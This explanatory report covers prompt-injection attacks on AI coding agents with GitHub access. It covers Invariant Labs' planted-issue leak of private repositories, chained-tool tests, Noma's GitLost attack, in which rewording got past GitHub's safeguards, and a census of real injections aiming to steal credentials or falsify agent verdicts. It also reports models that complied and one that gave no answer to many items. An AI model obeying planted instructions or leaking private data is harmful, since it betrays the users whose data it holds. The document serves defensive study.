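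Zhao and colleagues also tested whether such tools could be combined in a working attack. They built ten chains of three tools each, placed malicious text where the first tool would fetch it, and ran each chain ten times in Cursor with approvals switched off. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The most successful chain, which went from a web page to a local file to Gmail, worked eight times. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. It had all three labels, so toxic flow analysis would have flagged it, but they found it hard to make the model use such unrelated tools together.

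The choice of model mattered more than the choice of client. In a second test of the web-to-Gmail chain, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 attempts, and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60.

### Invariant's claims about novelty and alignment

Invariant described the GitHub attack as "among the first" discovered by its analyser for toxic agent flows, a term it had just invented. In a July post, it went further and credited itself with first uncovering the kinds of vulnerability behind the attack. The underlying pattern was older. Willison lists 14 earlier cases in which researchers showed that products could leak data in this way, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat in 2024. Invariant added a clear demonstration on a widely used MCP server and a name for the pattern.

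The July post also called toxic flow analysis the "first principled approach" to reducing these risks, which is hard to defend. Willison had written in April about CaMeL, a design that limits what untrusted text can make an agent do. In June, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer themselves were among the researchers who published design patterns for protecting agents against prompt injection. A narrower claim might have been easier to defend, since both of these approaches are for people building agents, whereas MCP-scan lets ordinary users check the tools they have already combined.

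Invariant also argues in the GitHub post that model alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developer intends, is not enough. It tested one model, Claude 4 Opus, and reported neither the number of attempts nor a success rate. One success is enough to show that a recent, carefully trained model can fail, but not to support Invariant's further claim that the attack affects any agent using the GitHub server "regardless of the underlying model". The results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both released later in 2025, count against that claim, although Zhao and colleagues tested a different chain of tools and didn't tailor their texts to each model.

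By 2026 the best models were much harder to fool. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents with 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He suggested that an attack might still work if a software package's setup instructions told the agent to run a second, malicious package. He has also argued that even 99% protection is a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

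The test doesn't show whether alignment alone would be enough, because the models ran in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks actions it judges dangerous. Invariant had recommended much the same approach in May 2025, using safeguards around the model to complement its training.

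## Who was responsible, and how GitHub and other vendors responded

Invariant Labs called the GitHub leak a critical vulnerability but wrote that GitHub alone could not fix it by patching the server, because the protection has to come from the system around the agent. Many programmers disputed that it was a vulnerability.

### Misconfiguration or design flaw?

The harshest criticism came from a blog post, flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume*, whose title refers to role-based access control, a decades-old way of limiting what each user can do. It lists four conditions for the attack: the user has to give the agent broad access, own both public and private repositories, ask about public issues after an attacker has planted one, and either switch off the confirmation prompts or click through them. The post argues that selecting the right repositories when creating a token removes the threat,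 and that a company selling a remedy should call it a "misconfiguration wizard".

Commenters on Hacker News raised similar objections to the Invariant Labs post. One compared the post to the many vulnerability reports that show only that an attacker who takes over an authorised program can do whatever that program is authorised to do. Others replied that the person who grants the access is not the person who exploits it.

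The critics are right that a token limited to the Pacman repository would have stopped the leak, but they are less convincing about how easily users can set one up. Beurer-Kellner, who put the popularity of broad tokens down to convenience, agreed in the thread that they were part of the problem and said that users trust the model "blindly". Several programmers then complained about GitHub's settings. One described how a user might face 20 to 30 separate permissions, give up and create a token that never expires and covers everything. Another admitted to having done this. A third could find no combination that covered his own repositories but excluded those of his organisations. Haulos' *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* reports three design issues that make it hard to give an agent a working token. These are anecdotes, but they come from the people best equipped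 to get the settings right, which suggests that GitHub's design is partly to blame.

Some tasks also need several repositories, and narrowing the token doesn't make those safe. If an agent has to consult a private design document to answer a public bug report, its token must cover both repositories, and the agent can then copy the document into its answer. The token limits what the agent can access, but not where the data may go afterwards. Invariant's diagnosis is better for such tasks, because no token setting would allow the task and prevent the leak.

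Invariant was less accurate about what GitHub could do. GitHub could not make models distinguish data from instructions, but its server handles every call, so it could limit what the agent reads and writes. One Hacker News commenter suggested that the server ask the user to confirm before the model writes to a public repository. The label "critical" is also too broad, since the danger is serious for someone whose agent runs unattended with a broad token but slight for someone with a narrow one. Docker went further than Invariant and ignored the same distinction when it wrote that nearly every AI workflow involving GitHub repositories was potentially exposed. Willison, commenting on the Invariant Labs post, admitted that he didn't know the best fix.

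### Secret scanning, hidden text and lockdown mode

In *Exfil through an approved tool*, Arora looked for a reply from GitHub to the disclosure and found none. A member of the public filed a reproduction of the attack with the server's developers in August 2025, and the report went stale without an official answer. But GitHub started adding protections to the server that month.

The first was a scan for secrets, meaning credentials such as passwords and access keys. GitHub announced that the remote version of the server, which GitHub hosts, would check the inputs of every tool call involving a public repository and block any call that contained a secret. This would not have stopped Invariant's attack, because Claude published no credentials, but it would have helped if one of the private READMEs had contained an access key. GitHub acknowledged that the scan "won't stop non-secret data leaks".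 According to GitHub's current documentation, the protection also covers private repositories that have its Advanced Security product, and users may be able to override a block.

In December 2025 GitHub added two measures to control what the agent reads. One, on by default, removes hidden text from issues and pull requests, including invisible characters, unsafe HTML and parts of code blocks that GitHub doesn't display. Without it, a maintainer might see a harmless bug report while the agent receives the same report with extra instructions. But Invariant's issue was written in visible, ordinary English, so this filter would have left it intact.

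The other measure, lockdown mode, is optional. In public repositories, it hides content written by anyone without push access (permission to change the repository's code). If the agent requests a single issue by an outsider, it gets an error, and outsiders' comments are left out of the results. A user of the server had proposed a similar filter by the time of the first press reports in 2025. DevClass called the idea "interesting but crude" because it would discard many useful contributions.

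Lockdown mode would probably have stopped the 2025 attack, since the planted issue came from an outsider. This is not certain because GitHub's announcement names the tools for reading individual issues and pull requests but not the one for listing a repository's issues, which can be an agent's first call. The mode also has a serious drawback, since it would have protected the user by hiding the issues they had asked Claude to address. GitHub's documentation for its own automated agents lists issue triage, the sorting and labelling of new reports, among the jobs for which maintainers can safely turn lockdown off if the workflow has other controls. A test in Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* confirmed that the server returns an outsider's issue as written when the mode is off.

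Lockdown mode also had bugs. The security company Aikido found that versions before 1.0.3 could misidentify who had push access and let outsiders' text through. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) describes a medium-severity flaw that made servers shared by several people run everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials. GitHub fixed this flaw in version 1.1.2, according to *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

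### Integrity and secrecy labels

In February 2026 GitHub released a preview of Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents inside its automation system, GitHub Actions. A maintainer writes the agent's task in plain English, and the agent starts when something happens in the repository, such as someone opening an issue. Nobody approves the agent's tool calls as it runs, so GitHub has to restrict in advance what the agent can read and do.

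GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes one of these restrictions. The system gives each item a level of trust, and the maintainer sets the lowest level that the agent may see:

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Merged | Code and pull requests that are already part of the project |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
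| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from new users with no history |

There is also a "blocked" level for named users, whose content the agent never sees. A maintainer can raise a single issue to "approved" with a label or an emoji reaction. This is more flexible than lockdown mode, because a maintainer can read a stranger's report and then release it to the agent.

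With the threshold at "approved", the filter would have kept Invariant's issue from the agent unless a maintainer approved it by hand. A maintainer might have done so, since the issue looked like a request for a better README. GitHub suggests "unapproved" for triage, and that setting would let in issues from an attacker who had already contributed to the project. The filter is part of Agentic Workflows, so it would not have protected Invariant's user, who was running Claude Desktop.

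Integrity filtering is half of an older security model called decentralized information flow control. In this model every agent and every piece of data carries two labels, each of which is a set of tags. The secrecy label records where data came from, and the integrity label records how trustworthy it is. If S is the secrecy label and I the integrity label, the rules are:

- An agent may **read** a resource if S(resource) ⊆ S(agent) and I(resource) ⊇ I(agent).
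- An agent may **write** to a resource if S(resource) ⊇ S(agent) and I(resource) ⊆ I(agent).

The read rule means that the agent needs clearance for the data and that the data must meet the agent's minimum level of trust. The secrecy half of the write rule prevents an agent with clearance for private data from writing anywhere less restricted. Suppose that the Pacman user's agent has clearance for the private Jupiter Star repository and a trust threshold low enough to admit strangers' issues:

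| Step | Secrecy check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the planted issue | The issue is public and has no secrecy tags | Allowed |
| Read the Jupiter Star README | The agent's label includes the Jupiter Star tag | Allowed |
| Open a pull request on Pacman | Pacman's label lacks the Jupiter Star tag | Blocked |

Here the data stays private even though the injection succeeds. A small program can do the check by comparing sets of tags, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Unlike Invariant's one-repository rule, the check would let an agent work across any number of public repositories. But once the agent in the earlier example had read the private design document, it could not answer the public bug report, and a person would have to post the answer.

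GitHub does not yet enforce the secrecy rules. GitHub Next writes that Agentic Workflows label and track data from private repositories but don't block its release, and that integrity filtering therefore "cannot prevent leaks across repos". It plans to add enforcement later. Enforcement would also help when there is no attacker, a case that filtering out strangers' text doesn't address. Glow's *PixelLeak* reported in September 2026 that more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations had become public on GitHub after developers asked agents to attach screenshots to their work.

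### GitLost

On 6 July 2026 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published an attack on Agentic Workflows that closely resembled Invariant's. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent then read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

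Noma's researchers filed a public issue that looked like a sales executive's notes from a customer meeting. They included a question about what the README files of other repositories contained among the routine points. The agent posted the answers, including the contents of a private README, in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but the researchers got past them by rewording the request.

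MCP Directory's *GitLost* shows that the leaked private README contained only a title and a three-word description. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the researchers also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README. The agent had read-only access, and a separate job published its comment. MCP Directory notes that this job limited the agent to posting a comment but didn't limit the comment's contents. GitHub has yet to enforce the secrecy rules that would have blocked the comment.

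Levi writes that an attacker only had to open an issue "and wait". This is true only if something assigns new issues automatically. Levi says an automation did so in the test, but MCP Directory says the researchers assigned the issue themselves.

The dispute of 2025 then started again. Developers commenting on Noma's test issue pointed out that the workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository, and that the agent reached the private one through a broader token the researchers had created. One quoted existing advice in GitHub's documentation to grant access to as few repositories as possible. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* blamed both an over-permissioned workflow and a safeguard "that could be talked around". MCP Directory replied that a demonstration has to create the conditions it demonstrates, and that the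 important question is how many organisations have a similar token. It suspects that quite a few do, but has no figures. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma also recommends minimal permissions, along with limits on what agents can post publicly.

The case for blaming the configuration is stronger in GitLost than it was in 2025, because the request came from a stranger, whereas Invariant's user owned the repositories and was entitled to ask for work on them. A Hacker News commenter sensibly proposed that an agent handling a stranger's request should have no permissions that the stranger lacks. However, GitHub also bears more responsibility than it did in 2025, when it supplied only the server. In GitLost it had also built the system around the agent, including the safeguards that failed.

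GitHub did not issue a code fix. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported two days after the disclosure that GitHub had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site, or added a warning about sharing keys between repositories that Noma had proposed for GitHub's documentation. On 30 July, Callahan (2026) wrote in *GitLost* that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but had not published a security advisory. GitHub may have made the change in the three weeks between the two reports, but Callahan doesn't quote the new text or date the change.

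By contrast, Anthropic changed its code after Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's tool for running Claude in GitHub Actions could expose credentials when it processed text written by strangers.

GitHub moved Agentic Workflows out of preview on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). By default, agents have read-only access and separate jobs do the writing. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns, however, that the protection depends on how each maintainer configures the workflow. Noma's test workflow already used both defaults, so they would not have prevented GitLost.

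### How often attackers try it

Invariant and Noma attacked their own accounts. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for attempts by other people. They searched about 145 million GitHub items, nearly all of them issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026, for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent may receive. They used language models to narrow the results, then reviewed the remaining 5,251 issues, pull requests and comments by hand.

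They found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, or about one per 3.3 million items, and four more in README files. Of the 43, 19 tried to steal credentials and other secrets from the agent's environment. Another 16 tried to use the agent for an unrelated task, and 11 of those came from one account that wanted agents to promote its repositories. The other eight tried to falsify an agent's verdict, for example by making it pass an issue it should have stopped. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers favour, so some may have been tests. But many attackers had prepared carefully. Nine attacks named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, and 19 were aimed at projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 texts were still online, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed, because closing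 an issue doesn't delete its text.

Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks on five current models, each acting as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted:

| Model | Complied | Pointed out the injection | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

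Only the smallest and fastest of the five models complied, in 19% of cases. A project is likely to choose a cheap model like this for a job that runs on every new issue. Opus was safe but gave no answer to about half the items. Each model produced only one response, using simulated tools, so the test covered only the first step of a longer attack like Invariant's.

When the researchers removed HTML comments, where malicious instructions are usually hidden, none of the models complied. This supports GitHub's decision to filter hidden text by default, but the result doesn't apply to attacks in visible text. Invariant's and Noma's issues both used visible text, so the census would have missed them. Its count is therefore a minimum, and attacks in visible text could be much more common.

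Removing every hidden comment would also disrupt legitimate work. Nakibly and Babo confirmed 2,281 hidden texts for AI agents in issues, pull requests and comments, and 1,519 of them were projects' notes to their own agents. They recommend removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it. They also advise against giving agents that read issues any secrets or write access they don't need, much as Invariant's critics did in 2025.
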